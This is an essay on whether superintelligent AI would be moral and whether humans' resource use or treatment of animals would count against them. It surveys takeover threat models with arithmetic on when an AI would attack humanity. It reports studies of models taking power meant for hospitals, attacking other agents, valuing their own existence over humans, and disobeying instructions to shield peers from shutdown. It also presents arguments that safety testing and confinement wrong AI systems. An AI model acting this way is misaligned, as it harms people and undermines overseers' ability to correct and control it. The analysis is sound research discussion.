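Moderate confidence in each of the three premises gives low confidence in all of them together. If each has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. If each has a probability of 0.9, the result is about 0.73. Being 90% sure of the conclusion would require being almost 97% sure of each premise.

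The premises may not be independent. If they tended to be true or false together, the combined probability could be as high as 0.7, and if each were false only when the other two were true, it could be as low as 0.1. But someone who gives premise 2 a probability of 0.7 assuming premise 1 is true, and premise 3 a probability of 0.7 assuming both of the others are true, should still multiply the three probabilities, which gives 0.34.

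The calculation concerns only how far people can rely on intelligence to make a system moral. The remaining 0.66 is not the probability of a catastrophe, because even if one of the premises is false, developers might still give a system good values, or it might pick them up from human writing. Hendrycks says that betting humanity's future on all three premises would be "folly".

The history of moral progress is weaker evidence that greater intelligence brings better morals than it first seems. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, mentions scholars who expect superintelligence to be benevolent because humans have become more peaceful. But those humans already had some capacity for sympathy, and they often gained from cooperating with the people they came to respect. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers whether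 AI might be kind because kindness benefits it, because it keeps a benevolent disposition, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. The paper judges each route either insufficient or unlikely to arise without deliberate design. For instance, kindness would stop benefiting an AI once humans had little left to offer it.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024), Leonard Dung answers two arguments that a superintelligence would have good goals. One is that moral thinking develops together with other kinds of thinking. The philosopher Peter Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence, and suggests that a system might not be able to lose its moral sensitivity without seriously damaging its general problem-solving. In a summary of his article, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's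 observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis.

Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner. It could write superb ethics papers and correctly say what it ought to do whenever someone asked. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on those answers. It would also have little reason to adopt a better goal, since this would normally lead to fewer paperclips. Aaronson's scientists were human beings who already cared about other people, so we can learn little from them about an intelligent system that never did.

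People do change their final goals, however, and Dung has to explain why a superintelligence might not. He suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as the need for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That is not very convincing, because hunger strikers starve themselves for a principle. His other explanation is stronger. Developers commonly train AI with a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, and they can train a system to score highly under almost any such rule. The boat-racing program, for example, became very good at pointlessly circling the same targets. Dung thinks the reward function determines such a system's goal, while MIRI thinks training may produce a different goal from the one the developers rewarded. On either account, the system's intelligence doesn't determine its goal.

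Dung also answers an argument that he takes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. If moral realism is true and people can know moral truths, a superintelligence would know them. If internalism is also true, it would be motivated to act on them. Dung replies by considering amoralists, people who can discuss ethics expertly but don't care about it. A strong internalist can accept that a professor of ethics could be like this, but would say that he isn't making genuine moral judgements when he calls something wrong. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. So even if internalism is true, a superintelligence that can discuss ethics expertly might still kill people.

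Dung's article seems to have received no published reply. A critic could start with a question Dung leaves open, whether developers can train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks with any reward function whatsoever. If some abilities can develop only in a system with certain goals, intelligence would limit which goals are possible. The critic would still have to show that those goals were good.

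The tendency to keep one's goals could also protect good values. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. Someone who loves babies would refuse it, even for a reward, because she cares now about what she would do afterwards. A superintelligence that truly cared about people could refuse to delete that concern for the same reason. Bostrom similarly argues that agents normally have reason to preserve their final goals. This tendency would preserve a paperclip maker's goal as well as a kind system's, so much depends on the values a system has when it becomes able to rewrite itself. Sekatskaya thinks developers undermine good values by forcing them on a system, because it may treat imposed values as outside constraints and remove them when it can.

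### When correct morals are bad for people

A superintelligence could discover the true morality, follow it faithfully and still be terrible for humans. Hendrycks considers several moral theories it might adopt. A utilitarian system would try to maximise the pleasure of all sentient beings, and might replace humans with AI systems that produced more pleasure from the same resources. A system that followed Kant would not kill or lie to people, but it would not necessarily care whether they had good lives.

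The philosopher John Rawls offers more hope. He asks people to design a society without knowing what position they will occupy in it, and argues that they would protect whoever is worst off. But the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the society with the highest average wellbeing. Suppose that in one society nine people have a wellbeing of 10 and the tenth has 1, while in another all ten have 8. Rawls would choose the second, because its worst-off member has more, and Harsanyi the first, because its average is 9.1. If an AI reasoned like Harsanyi, humans could be in the position of the tenth person. An AI could also leave humans out of the calculation, just as people imagining Rawls's choice rarely consider that they might be born as cows.

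Moral extension risk is a related danger that can arise from ordinary human values. Many people think a human matters more than a mouse because humans can make long-term plans, create art and enjoy deeper relationships. A superintelligence might create digital minds that could feel more happiness, suffer less and understand far more than people, and conclude by the same reasoning that these minds mattered more. Suppose it weighed beings by their capacity for happiness and could use a region's energy to support either a million humans, who count for 1 each, or a thousand digital minds, who count for 10,000 each. The digital minds would total ten million and the humans one million, so it would favor the digital minds.

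Such a system might do well on ordinary moral tests. If someone asked whether to rescue a child or a dog, or how much to spend on a hospital, it would answer much as people do, because humans have the greatest capacities in those examples. Its answers would become dangerous only when something with greater capacities competed with humans. It might also regard every year's delay in creating a better world as a serious moral loss.

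One reply is that capacities stop mattering above a certain threshold. On this view, every being intelligent or sensitive enough to pass the threshold counts equally, so a superior mind cannot outrank a human. But the best use of resources would then be to support the qualifying minds that need the least. If a human needs 100 units of energy and a digital mind just above the threshold needs 1, the system could use the energy for one human to support a hundred digital minds that each count as much as the human. The system would also have to decide how to count minds that can merge and split. If two qualifying minds become one, their claims might be halved, and if one copies itself a thousand times, it might gain a thousand claims.

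A similar problem arises if each increase in capacity adds less weight than the last. Suppose a mind with capacity 1 counts for 1, a mind with capacity 3 counts for 2, and energy use rises in proportion to capacity. Three small minds would then use as much energy as one large mind, but count for 3 rather than 2. The system would again favour large numbers of minds that each use little energy, and nothing guarantees that humans would use the least.

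An advanced AI might hold that harming existing people is much worse than failing to create new ones. That view would protect humans from being harmed to make way for minds that do not exist yet. But another developer or AI system might create such minds anyway, and they would then have moral claims of their own. A more direct safeguard would be to commit AI to humanity's continued existence, much as a government defends its own citizens. Critics could call this speciesism, but supporters could reply that parents may put their own children first without believing that other children matter less.

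People can disagree about whether any of this would be a failure. Dung observes that if human extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. *AI Risk Skepticism* mentions the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who has argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. Hendrycks asks whether the true morality would be good for humans, which is the more useful question for someone deciding whether a handover is safe.

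Even a much gentler system might interfere in people's lives. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, but ask whether AI would eventually have to police human values. Sekatskaya argues that an AI system would have a duty to disobey instructions it found to conflict with moral truth. Such disobedience would be welcome if a general had ordered a massacre, but less welcome to a family whose savings the system confiscated to feed people in greater need, even if the system was right.

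### What the morals of present models can show

Language models can already discuss moral problems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reports that they seem to get better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves, but it also concludes that they lack an equivalent of biological drives and values. If so, a system's moral reasoning can improve without the system coming to care about anything. This would fit Dung's distinction between ability and motivation.

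Training is also an obvious source of the improvement. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that early systems performed so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless. He says this changed with instruction-tuning, which trains models to follow instructions. Sekatskaya describes how models can absorb moral norms from human writing, and developers then reward cooperative answers and penalise antisocial ones. A more capable model may therefore be better at learning human morals without having discovered any moral truth for itself.

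Researchers disagree about how good AI models' moral reasoning is. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, examine recent research that reached broadly pessimistic conclusions about leading models. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, tests reach different results because they define moral competence differently. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mainly check whether models match human judgements. Such a test would penalise a model for correctly disagreeing with most humans.

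If today's level of intelligence were enough to lead every system to the same moral truths, leading models should agree on ethical questions. *Philosophy-Bench* (2026) tested them on 100 everyday ethical scenarios, including misuse of data in sales and breaches of protocol in cancer care, and found that they diverged. This is weak evidence against the idea that greater intelligence leads to moral agreement, because the models may not be intelligent enough yet. Agreement would also have been weak evidence for the idea, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

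A better experiment would try to distinguish the values a system discovers from those it imitates. *A testable approach to AI value alignment*, a forum post, asks whether a superintelligence built in the 1800s would have been a success if it had permitted slavery, as many people then did. It argues that values could converge where a goal refers to something that reasoning and evidence can reveal. For example, a system told to promote human wellbeing might discover that slavery destroys it. A related proposal, *Value convergence through rational inquiry*, would count it as evidence against convergence if models needed explicit moral data to behave ethically at all.

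The experiment would be hard to control, because almost everything people write carries moral assumptions. A history of the cotton trade may never call slavery wrong but still describe the whippings in words that reveal the author's opinion. If a model trained on carefully filtered text condemned slavery, researchers would have to rule out that it had learned this from such hints. They would also need to see what the model did when acting on its conclusion conflicted with its other goals, since it could give a sincere-sounding answer without giving up any of them.

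Tests could also look directly for moral extension risk. *MORU*, a set of 201 questions, tests whether compassion that a model learned from material about animals extends to aliens, digital minds and vulnerable humans. A high score would suggest that the compassion extends beyond the training examples, but it could come either from a model that would protect everyone or from one that would sacrifice its human users for more capable minds. Distinguishing the two would require questions that set the interests of humans against those of more capable beings. Even then, the model would only be describing what it would choose, without having the power to act on that choice.

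## Whether human use of resources would count against humans

A superintelligence might disapprove of people burning fuel, clearing forests and throwing away food, or it might want the fuel and land for itself. Writers often treat these as one claim, but they have different consequences. Only a disapproving system would care what people used electricity for, because a kilowatt-hour from an empty office is worth as much to a competitor as one from a hospital. People could placate a disapproving system by wasting less, but a competitor would still want whatever they went on using.

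A system might also disapprove of people without acting on it. It could think that humanity had squandered its oil and still give people all the energy they asked for. Van Belle's scorecard, which includes sustainability, covers only the system's opinion of people, not the system's own demand for resources.

### Gawdat's argument from entropy

Gawdat expects a superior intelligence to refuse to fight once generals have handed their armies over to it. On Digital Disruption, he argues this from physics. Entropy is a measure of disorder, and the universe as a whole moves from order towards chaos. Gawdat thinks the role of intelligence is to restore order, and that the most intelligent beings do this most efficiently, without wasting resources or lives and while avoiding conflicts that would only lead to more. He concludes that superior intelligence is altruistic by definition.

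The physics does not support this. A refrigerator creates order inside by pumping heat into the kitchen, and total entropy still goes up. Living things and computers work the same way, so a superintelligence that built cities would also increase the universe's entropy. If it wanted to limit entropy, it would have more reason to put out the Sun than to stop a war, because the Sun produces far more entropy.

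Gawdat could drop the physics and keep the claim about efficiency, but efficiency depends on a goal. An electric heater is efficient if the goal is heat, but not if the goal is light. When Gawdat lists lives among the things an efficient system would not waste, he has already assumed that the system values them. If its goal were to carry out as many calculations as possible, it would count heated homes, farms and people as waste. The orthogonality thesis applies here again, since a system's skill at avoiding waste doesn't determine what it counts as waste.

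A better argument for peace is that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two equally matched AI systems dispute 100 units of resources, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. Each expects to get 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units from a fight, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. This fits Gawdat's picture of two systems settling a war in a microsecond.

Now suppose that humanity faces a superintelligence that has a 99% chance of winning and would lose 1 by fighting. The superintelligence expects 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98 from fighting, so it will prefer peace only if people keep less than 2. Peace is still more efficient than war, but the terms would be terrible for people unless 2% of what was in dispute was a large amount.

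### When humans are the waste

The utilitarian AI that Hendrycks imagines shares Gawdat's dislike of waste, but it could decide to replace humans because they take up too much space and energy, not to punish them for extravagance. Humanity uses about 2,400 watts per person on average, while a human body at rest needs about 100. If a digital mind could feel as much pleasure on 10 watts, even a hermit who owned nothing would need ten times as much power for the same pleasure, so people could not save themselves by living simply.

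Hendrycks suggests a safeguard that he calls a moral parliament. The AI would simulate a debate among delegates for different moral theories, with seats allotted according to how likely people think each theory is to be true. He gives utilitarians 40% of the seats, followers of Kant 30% and believers in virtue ethics 30%. The utilitarians might want to replace humanity, which the Kantians would strongly oppose. The two could agree that humans will survive, as the Kantians insist, and that the AI will make them as happy as possible, which matters more to the utilitarians. The bargain depends on no theory having a majority, since utilitarians with 60% of the seats could outvote everyone else. Developers would also still face the alignment problem of getting the system to obey its parliament.

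Current language models don't answer moral questions the way Hendrycks's utilitarian would. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measured two attitudes that utilitarians combine: impartial beneficence, which means giving everyone's good equal weight, and a willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Most models strongly endorsed the first and strongly rejected the second, a combination that didn't match any particular moral theory or the views of ordinary people. Replacing humanity with happier machines would mean harming all of humanity for the greater good, so these models would presumably oppose it, at least when answering a questionnaire.

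### The indifferent system

An AI would not need a moral theory to compete with humans for resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 forum post, Nate Soares of MIRI considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He repeats his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that humans are "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

Soares argues that the system could use everything, including Earth, even though asteroids and the Sun offer far more energy and material. It would harvest the biosphere as long as that yielded more energy than the harvesting used. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze without the system ever touching it.

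He adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could rival the first, and that killing them might be easier than watching them forever. He also does not expect people to survive by being useful. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and many of those that remain are alive because somebody likes horses. A superintelligence would have to like people in much the same way, and nobody knows how to ensure that it does.

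Soares also estimates, from memory, that burning the living matter in a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. That is plausible for land, but most of the planet is ocean, which holds little living matter. All living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about 2 × 10^22 joules. Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in about a day and a half, so the system could get the same amount by collecting sunlight for that long instead of destroying all life on Earth.

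### What it would cost to spare people

The figures below show how small a part of the solar system's energy people depend on.

| Flow of energy | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10^26 | All of it |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| Human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 1 part in 19 trillion |

A system that enclosed the Sun but let through Earth's usual sunlight would give up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. Replacing the energy people now generate would take even less, but people also need sunlight for crops and warmth, so the larger figure is the fairer measure. The 2% of the Sun's energy that a superintelligence might concede to avoid a fight would be almost 400 billion times what people now generate.

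The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in reply to Soares. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. In his view, the main drawback of sparing people is delay, because industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He thought keeping Earth liveable might slow the AI by about a month. If galaxies moved out of the AI's reach over something like ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 120 billion of its resources, which is within his range.

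People routinely spend more than a trillionth of their wealth on things they care little about. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that humanity would pay far more than that to protect the environment, or out of respect for gods that most people don't believe in. A system would leave people alone if it cared about them enough to give up a trillionth of its resources.

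Soares thinks getting a system to care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He accepts that a system might well end up caring a little about something resembling humans, but he fears it would then build the version it preferred. He compares this to nature lovers who might redesign the wilderness so that animals no longer suffered, with a result that could be pleasant but would contain different animals.

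Because sparing people would take so few resources, a system's small dislikes matter as much as its small kindnesses. Suppose that sparing people takes a billionth of all resources, and the system values their survival at a millionth. It will spare them. But if it also values turning Earth into a monument at two millionths, it will build the monument instead. Christiano himself says that tiny preferences in either direction would outweigh the resources at stake, and he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

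Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied to the point about rival superintelligences that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with the human's own body, so the system could spare the energy to watch people. He also thought it might keep them alive for trade or scientific study, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. I find the argument about guards the most useful part of his reply, because it removes a reason for killing people that would apply even to a system with plenty of energy.

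### A system that cannot leave Earth

All of this assumes a system that can reach the rest of the solar system. Until it can, it has to get power, land and chips on Earth, where people need them too. People already own the power stations and chip factories, and farms occupy more than a third of the land. Human energy use is only about 1/8,500 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which again suggests that keeping people would take few resources, but computers can't use sunlight until somebody has built panels and cables.

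Fighting over resources makes sense only if they are scarce and worth more than what would be lost in the fight. Let R be the share of everything the system could hope to obtain that people now hold, and p its chance of taking that share. Let C be what the system would lose by fighting, and K the value it places on leaving people alone, whether because it cares slightly about them or because it trades with them. The system gains by attacking if p × R is greater than C + K. K is assumed to be 0.001 throughout.

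A system is dangerous when it can defeat humanity but cannot yet leave Earth. An early system might have R = 0.5 but only a 10% chance of winning, and it might lose 0.2 by fighting. It would expect to gain 0.05 and lose 0.201 in total, so it does not attack. A stronger system that is still confined to Earth might have a 90% chance of winning and lose only 0.05 by fighting. It would expect to gain 0.45 and lose 0.051 in total, so it attacks. Once it can use the whole solar system, R falls to less than a billionth, and even its slight concern for people is enough to protect them.

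An AI system could wait until it was able to leave Earth, unless it had rivals. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. If two equally large systems each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to keep Earth liveable, it ends up with half the other's capacity. The pause would make almost no difference to AI systems as a whole, but the one that paused could lose everything. Hendrycks expects competition to eliminate this kind of restraint over time, because systems that value anything above their own spread lose ground to those that don't. Soares expects a single system to win too quickly for long resource wars, which would remove this danger but leave people dependent on that system's preferences.

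People could also die without the system wanting anything they own. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that industrial expansion might kill people by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans. A rough calculation shows the effect of heat alone. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If fusion reactors released the same amount of heat again, the planet's absolute temperature would rise by a factor of about 1.19 (the fourth root of 2). The average would go from 15°C to about 69°C, before counting the further warming from extra water vapour. This would require a 6,000-fold increase in energy use, which is fewer than 13 doublings. Solar panels on the ground would cause much less warming, because most of the sunlight they collect would have heated the planet anyway.

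### AI's own consumption

A system that disapproved of human energy use would also have to judge its own. According to the International Energy Agency, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 billion watts and roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity use. The figure includes uses such as email and video, but the agency expected it to more than double by 2030, largely because of AI.

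The system might blame people for the energy they had used to create it, though that would be odd, or it might regard that energy as the only resource they had used wisely. Existing models disagree about such matters. Bush, Pauly and colleagues (2025), in *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, gave sustainability questionnaires to five models and found that they differed even on whether AI and sustainability were compatible.

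At present, people decide whether a town's spare electricity goes to a data centre or to new homes. After a handover, the system that needed the electricity might make that decision itself. Suppose the ministry's cyber-defence system controls the substations during a very cold week, and there is not enough power for both its servers and a suburb. Without any hostility towards the residents, it could cut off the suburb and honestly explain that an attacker might bring down the whole grid if its servers lost power.

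### What tests of current models show

No one seems to have published a test of whether current models would hold humans' use of resources against them. The closest tests measure models' environmental attitudes or place models in simulated shortages.

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, asked 31 models questions from a German survey of environmental awareness. The models rated statements, for example that people should not use more raw materials than can grow back, or that they should accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment. Nineteen models scored above the average German on both emotional concern and environmental thinking, and only four scored below the average on both. Larger models were not significantly greener than smaller ones, so the results give no sign that disapproval of waste increases with capability.

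The models' concern also depended partly on who the user claimed to be. Kunkel and colleagues had users introduce themselves as, for example, a finance chief or a campaign group employee. On a chart with two ten-point scales, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved an average of 1.93 points from its usual position, and GPT-5.2 moved 0.74. Most models also valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at 50 to 200 euros, well below the German Environment Agency's figure of 300. A model that agrees people should consume less may be giving sensible advice rather than holding their consumption against them.

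Competition is easier to simulate. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed four copies of a model in a game. Each copy lost one unit of power per turn and had to survive for 13 turns. The copies could draw on a shared battery or take ten units at a time from a power grid. The researchers told the copies that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that tapping it was forbidden because it harmed people.

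The 11 models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid. Four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it 31 times per game on average when power was scarce, although dividing the battery equally would have kept them all alive. They still tapped it about 20 times when they started with enough power to survive without tapping it, so a system may take what people need even when it has no good reason to. However, these are old models, and they may have treated the hospitals as part of a game.

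*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested the effect of calling the situation a game. Two agents were running out of energy, and each could attack the other or share. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials with the ordinary instructions but in 17% when the instructions described a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials either way, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests as few as six trials of each kind. The victims were other AI agents rather than people.

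Neither simulation can distinguish disapproval from competition, because any people in them are always using the power for something worthwhile. Researchers could separate the two by connecting the grid to a hospital in some games and to an empty casino with its lights on in others. Taking power only from the casino would indicate disapproval of how people used it, while taking it equally often from both would indicate competition for the power.

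## Whether the treatment of animals and AI systems would count against humans

An AI system that had no opinion about gambling might still object to the slaughter of animals. Or it might learn from it how the strong may treat the weak. People's treatment of AI systems could matter for the same reasons. Systems that read about how people tested and deleted their predecessors might one day have power over those people.

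### The animal analogy

People often defend their treatment of animals by pointing out that humans are more intelligent, and a superintelligence could defend its treatment of humans the same way. Marina Bolotnikova, in a Vox essay that TIME quotes, says people use their supposedly superior intellect to rationalise caging and killing animals. The excerpt in beSpacific's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* adds that people who fear being outthought by machines comfort themselves that humans, at least, can feel. But pigs can feel too, and that has done little to protect them from people.

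The analogy doesn't settle which animals humans would resemble. People eat pigs, but they also take dogs to the vet and spend large sums on saving pandas. An AI might also sort beings differently, for instance by whether they can learn mathematics. Humans would then be in the group that can, and people have generally treated members of that group better than pigs.

Humans and pigs can both suffer, which is the obvious reason to group them together. An AI that cared about suffering would therefore have a reason to treat humans well, whatever they had done to pigs, unless it also believed in punishment. An AI that did not care about suffering would have no moral objection to pig farms.

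A simpler reply is that developers who knew how to make an AI care about the suffering of animals could just as well make it care about humans directly. People could then go on eating pork without any risk from AI. Eating pork might still be wrong because of the harm to pigs, but the argument about AI would give no further reason to think so.

This reply works if developers choose an AI system's values, but not if the system learns them from sources that nobody fully controls. Modern systems learn from human text, so one might pick up the principle that more intelligent beings may use less intelligent ones, even if nobody wanted to teach it that. Developers could add a rule that humans come first, but they could not be sure whether the system would follow that rule or the principle in a situation its training didn't cover.

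If an AI's values come from text, though, they depend more on what people write about animals than on how people treat them. An AI would learn nothing from a farm that nobody mentioned. If every farm closed tomorrow, the old cookbooks and hunting stories would still be in the training data. Someone who gave up meat only to set an example for AI would therefore achieve more by writing about the decision.

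### What language models have learned about animals

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that farmers slaughter more than 70 billion animals and over 100 billion farmed fish a year. The paper presents three studies of language models' responses to this practice.

The first study used 1,003 statements about 44 kinds of animal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements and three people checked them. A typical one praises a new jacket of genuine pig skin. Seventeen models judged whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average they called 86% speciesist but only 34% wrong. Every statement was speciesist, so a model that applied the label to everything would have scored 100%, which makes the 86% weak evidence that the models understood the idea. The moral judgments are more informative. The models condemned 49% of the statements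 about fur, 38% of those about hunting and 28% of those about meat, which is roughly how Western societies rank these practices.

More capable models were no more likely to condemn the statements. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of them. If greater intelligence alone led to concern for animals, the figures should have risen.

For the second study, Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven models three tests that psychologists had already used on Americans. The Speciesism Scale measures how strongly someone agrees with statements such as one saying that humans may use animals however they want. In the boat dilemmas, two boats are sinking and there is time to save only one. One boat may hold a single human and the other up to 100 dogs or pigs. In the medicine dilemmas, there is one dose for two dying patients, who may be humans or chimpanzees and have high or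 low cognitive ability.

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Speciesism Scale, from 1 (low) to 7 (high) | About 3.6 on average | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| One human or several dogs or pigs | Adults favour the human, children much less so | Nearly always the human, even against 100 animals |
| Human or chimpanzee of equal ability | The human | No preference |
| Human or more able chimpanzee | The human | Five favour the chimpanzee, two have no preference |

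So the models expressed less speciesism than people on the questionnaire but showed more in the boat dilemmas. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models value cognitive ability rather than species. If so, they would save a human from drowning before a hundred dogs because they assume that humans have greater abilities, and would stop favouring the human once told otherwise. The models may also have seen these questionnaires in training and learned which answers sound ethical. And since the medicine dilemmas include a lot of information about ability, the models may have concluded that the question was about ability.

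The third study tested what models write when nobody asks for their moral opinion. Four models had to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, they went along with the prompt 59% of the time on average, though Gemini 1.5 Pro usually objected. They refused 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. The models made excuses for the violence in 19% of the texts about farmed animals and in under 1% of those about the other animals.

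The models protect dogs but not pigs, which is good evidence that they copy human attitudes. A system that had worked out its own view of suffering would be unlikely to make this distinction, which makes sense only as a habit of the culture the training text came from.

It is much weaker evidence for the animal analogy. Nearly everything people write puts humans above animals, so a model that copied those attitudes exactly would protect humans. The danger is that a system might learn a rule behind the attitudes, that more able beings are entitled to more, and apply that rule once it is more able than humans. The five models that preferred the cleverer chimpanzee came closest to this, and their preference resembles the moral extension risk described earlier. But they were choosing whom to rescue, and someone can rescue a surgeon before a retired clerk without believing that surgeons are entitled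 to exploit clerks.

Researchers could examine this further by replacing the chimpanzee with an AI system more capable than the human. They could also describe the patients by an irrelevant trait, such as height. If models then favoured the taller patient, the chimpanzee result would probably reflect how models respond to hints more than what they value.

### Whether models put AI first

A model could also rank AI systems above humans without holding any theory about ability. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 models among 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two states at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option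 would count as indifferent.

They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which measures how inconsistent the model's choices are. The probability that the model chooses x over y is Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ converts the gap into a probability. The model should choose x about 84% of the time if μx is 1 higher than μy and each variance is 0.5, and half the time if the averages are equal.

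A model's preferences are coherent when such numbers predict its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. Coherence generally increased with size. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems that go beyond repeating biases from training, and report that some models valued their own existence above human well-being.

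Coherence shows that the answers are not random, but it doesn't show where they came from. A model that had learned a consistent character from science fiction would also give consistent answers. The forced choice leaves a model no way to reject the question, and Jotautaitė and colleagues warn against reading too much into multiple-choice tests of language models. The model also gives up nothing by answering "A", so the answer cannot show what it would give up to stay in existence.

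Mazeika and colleagues also changed one model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside the training examples. If that worked equally well for all values, the simple reply to the animal analogy would again be much stronger, because developers could replace any bad values a system had learned from cookbooks, provided they found them first.

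Some evidence comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), which found that leading models sometimes disobey their instructions in order to protect another AI system from shutdown, especially one that has cooperated with them. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the instructions had not mentioned protecting other systems (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

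A replication gives a reason to doubt that this is solidarity among machines. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* confirmed the direction of the effect, though not its size. It found no sign of a special loyalty to AI, since models protected a human colleague from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI system from shutdown. Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) mentions two ordinary explanations. Models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from their training text, or they may have extended their training against causing harm to include harm to software. Either would still be a problem for a company that uses one AI system to check another.

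### Whether making AI safe could wrong it

The models that protected other systems might have been right to do so if those systems were moral patients. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that aligning such a system is likely to wrong it. They think a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests.

Bradley and Saad's main example is Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. A company called OpenMind combines scans of thousands of volunteers, runs the result through millions of years of simulated mental activity until it thinks clearly, and then tests whether it is safe to sell. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this process.

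| Wrong | What OpenMind does |
|---|---|
| Creation | Makes Emma as a tool, knowing that it will harm her |
| Destruction | Deletes many versions of her |
| Suffering | Makes her anxious or afraid until unwanted thoughts stop |
| Deception | Makes her believe that she has escaped when she is still in a test |
| Brainwashing | Erases beliefs, such as that humans should not dominate AI |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts without telling her |
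| Exploitation | Sells her labour and does not pay her |
| Confinement | Stops her whenever she tries to leave |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities, including the ability to revise her own values |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, no property and no right to make contracts |

Several of these are standard safety measures. To find out what a system does when it thinks nobody is watching, a developer has to watch it secretly. A developer who fears that a system is disloyal and waiting for its chance also has good reason to let it believe that it has escaped. Emma's mind may also be unlike any human mind, so she might suffer in ways that nobody would recognise. OpenMind would therefore also have to rule out wrongs that are not on the list.

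OpenMind could argue that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not exist without the tests. Bradley and Saad reply that having once supported a colleague's pay rise does not excuse punching her in the nose, and that a pleasant life for one version of Emma cannot make up for what happened to another version that OpenMind deleted. They also doubt that companies would pay to give AI systems pleasant lives, since most shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well.

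OpenMind could also argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first and treat its emulations worse. This is the same reasoning that drives Gawdat's arms race, and Bradley and Saad object that it is self-fulfilling, since if every company acts on it, they will all have the ruthless rivals they feared.

OpenMind might instead try to make Emma want the treatment. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious space probe that joyfully plunges into the Sun because its makers designed it to want to. But nobody could give Emma such a wish at the start. OpenMind would have to train it into her, using the same methods that need her consent, and she could not give informed consent while the company was deceiving her.

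This argument does not require certainty that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad consider it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that she has interests comparable to a human's. In the last stage of testing alone, copies of Emma live through about 10 billion subjective years, so even a 1% chance gives an expected 100 million years of such treatment for beings with those interests. It would be unacceptable for an airline to impose a comparable risk on its passengers.

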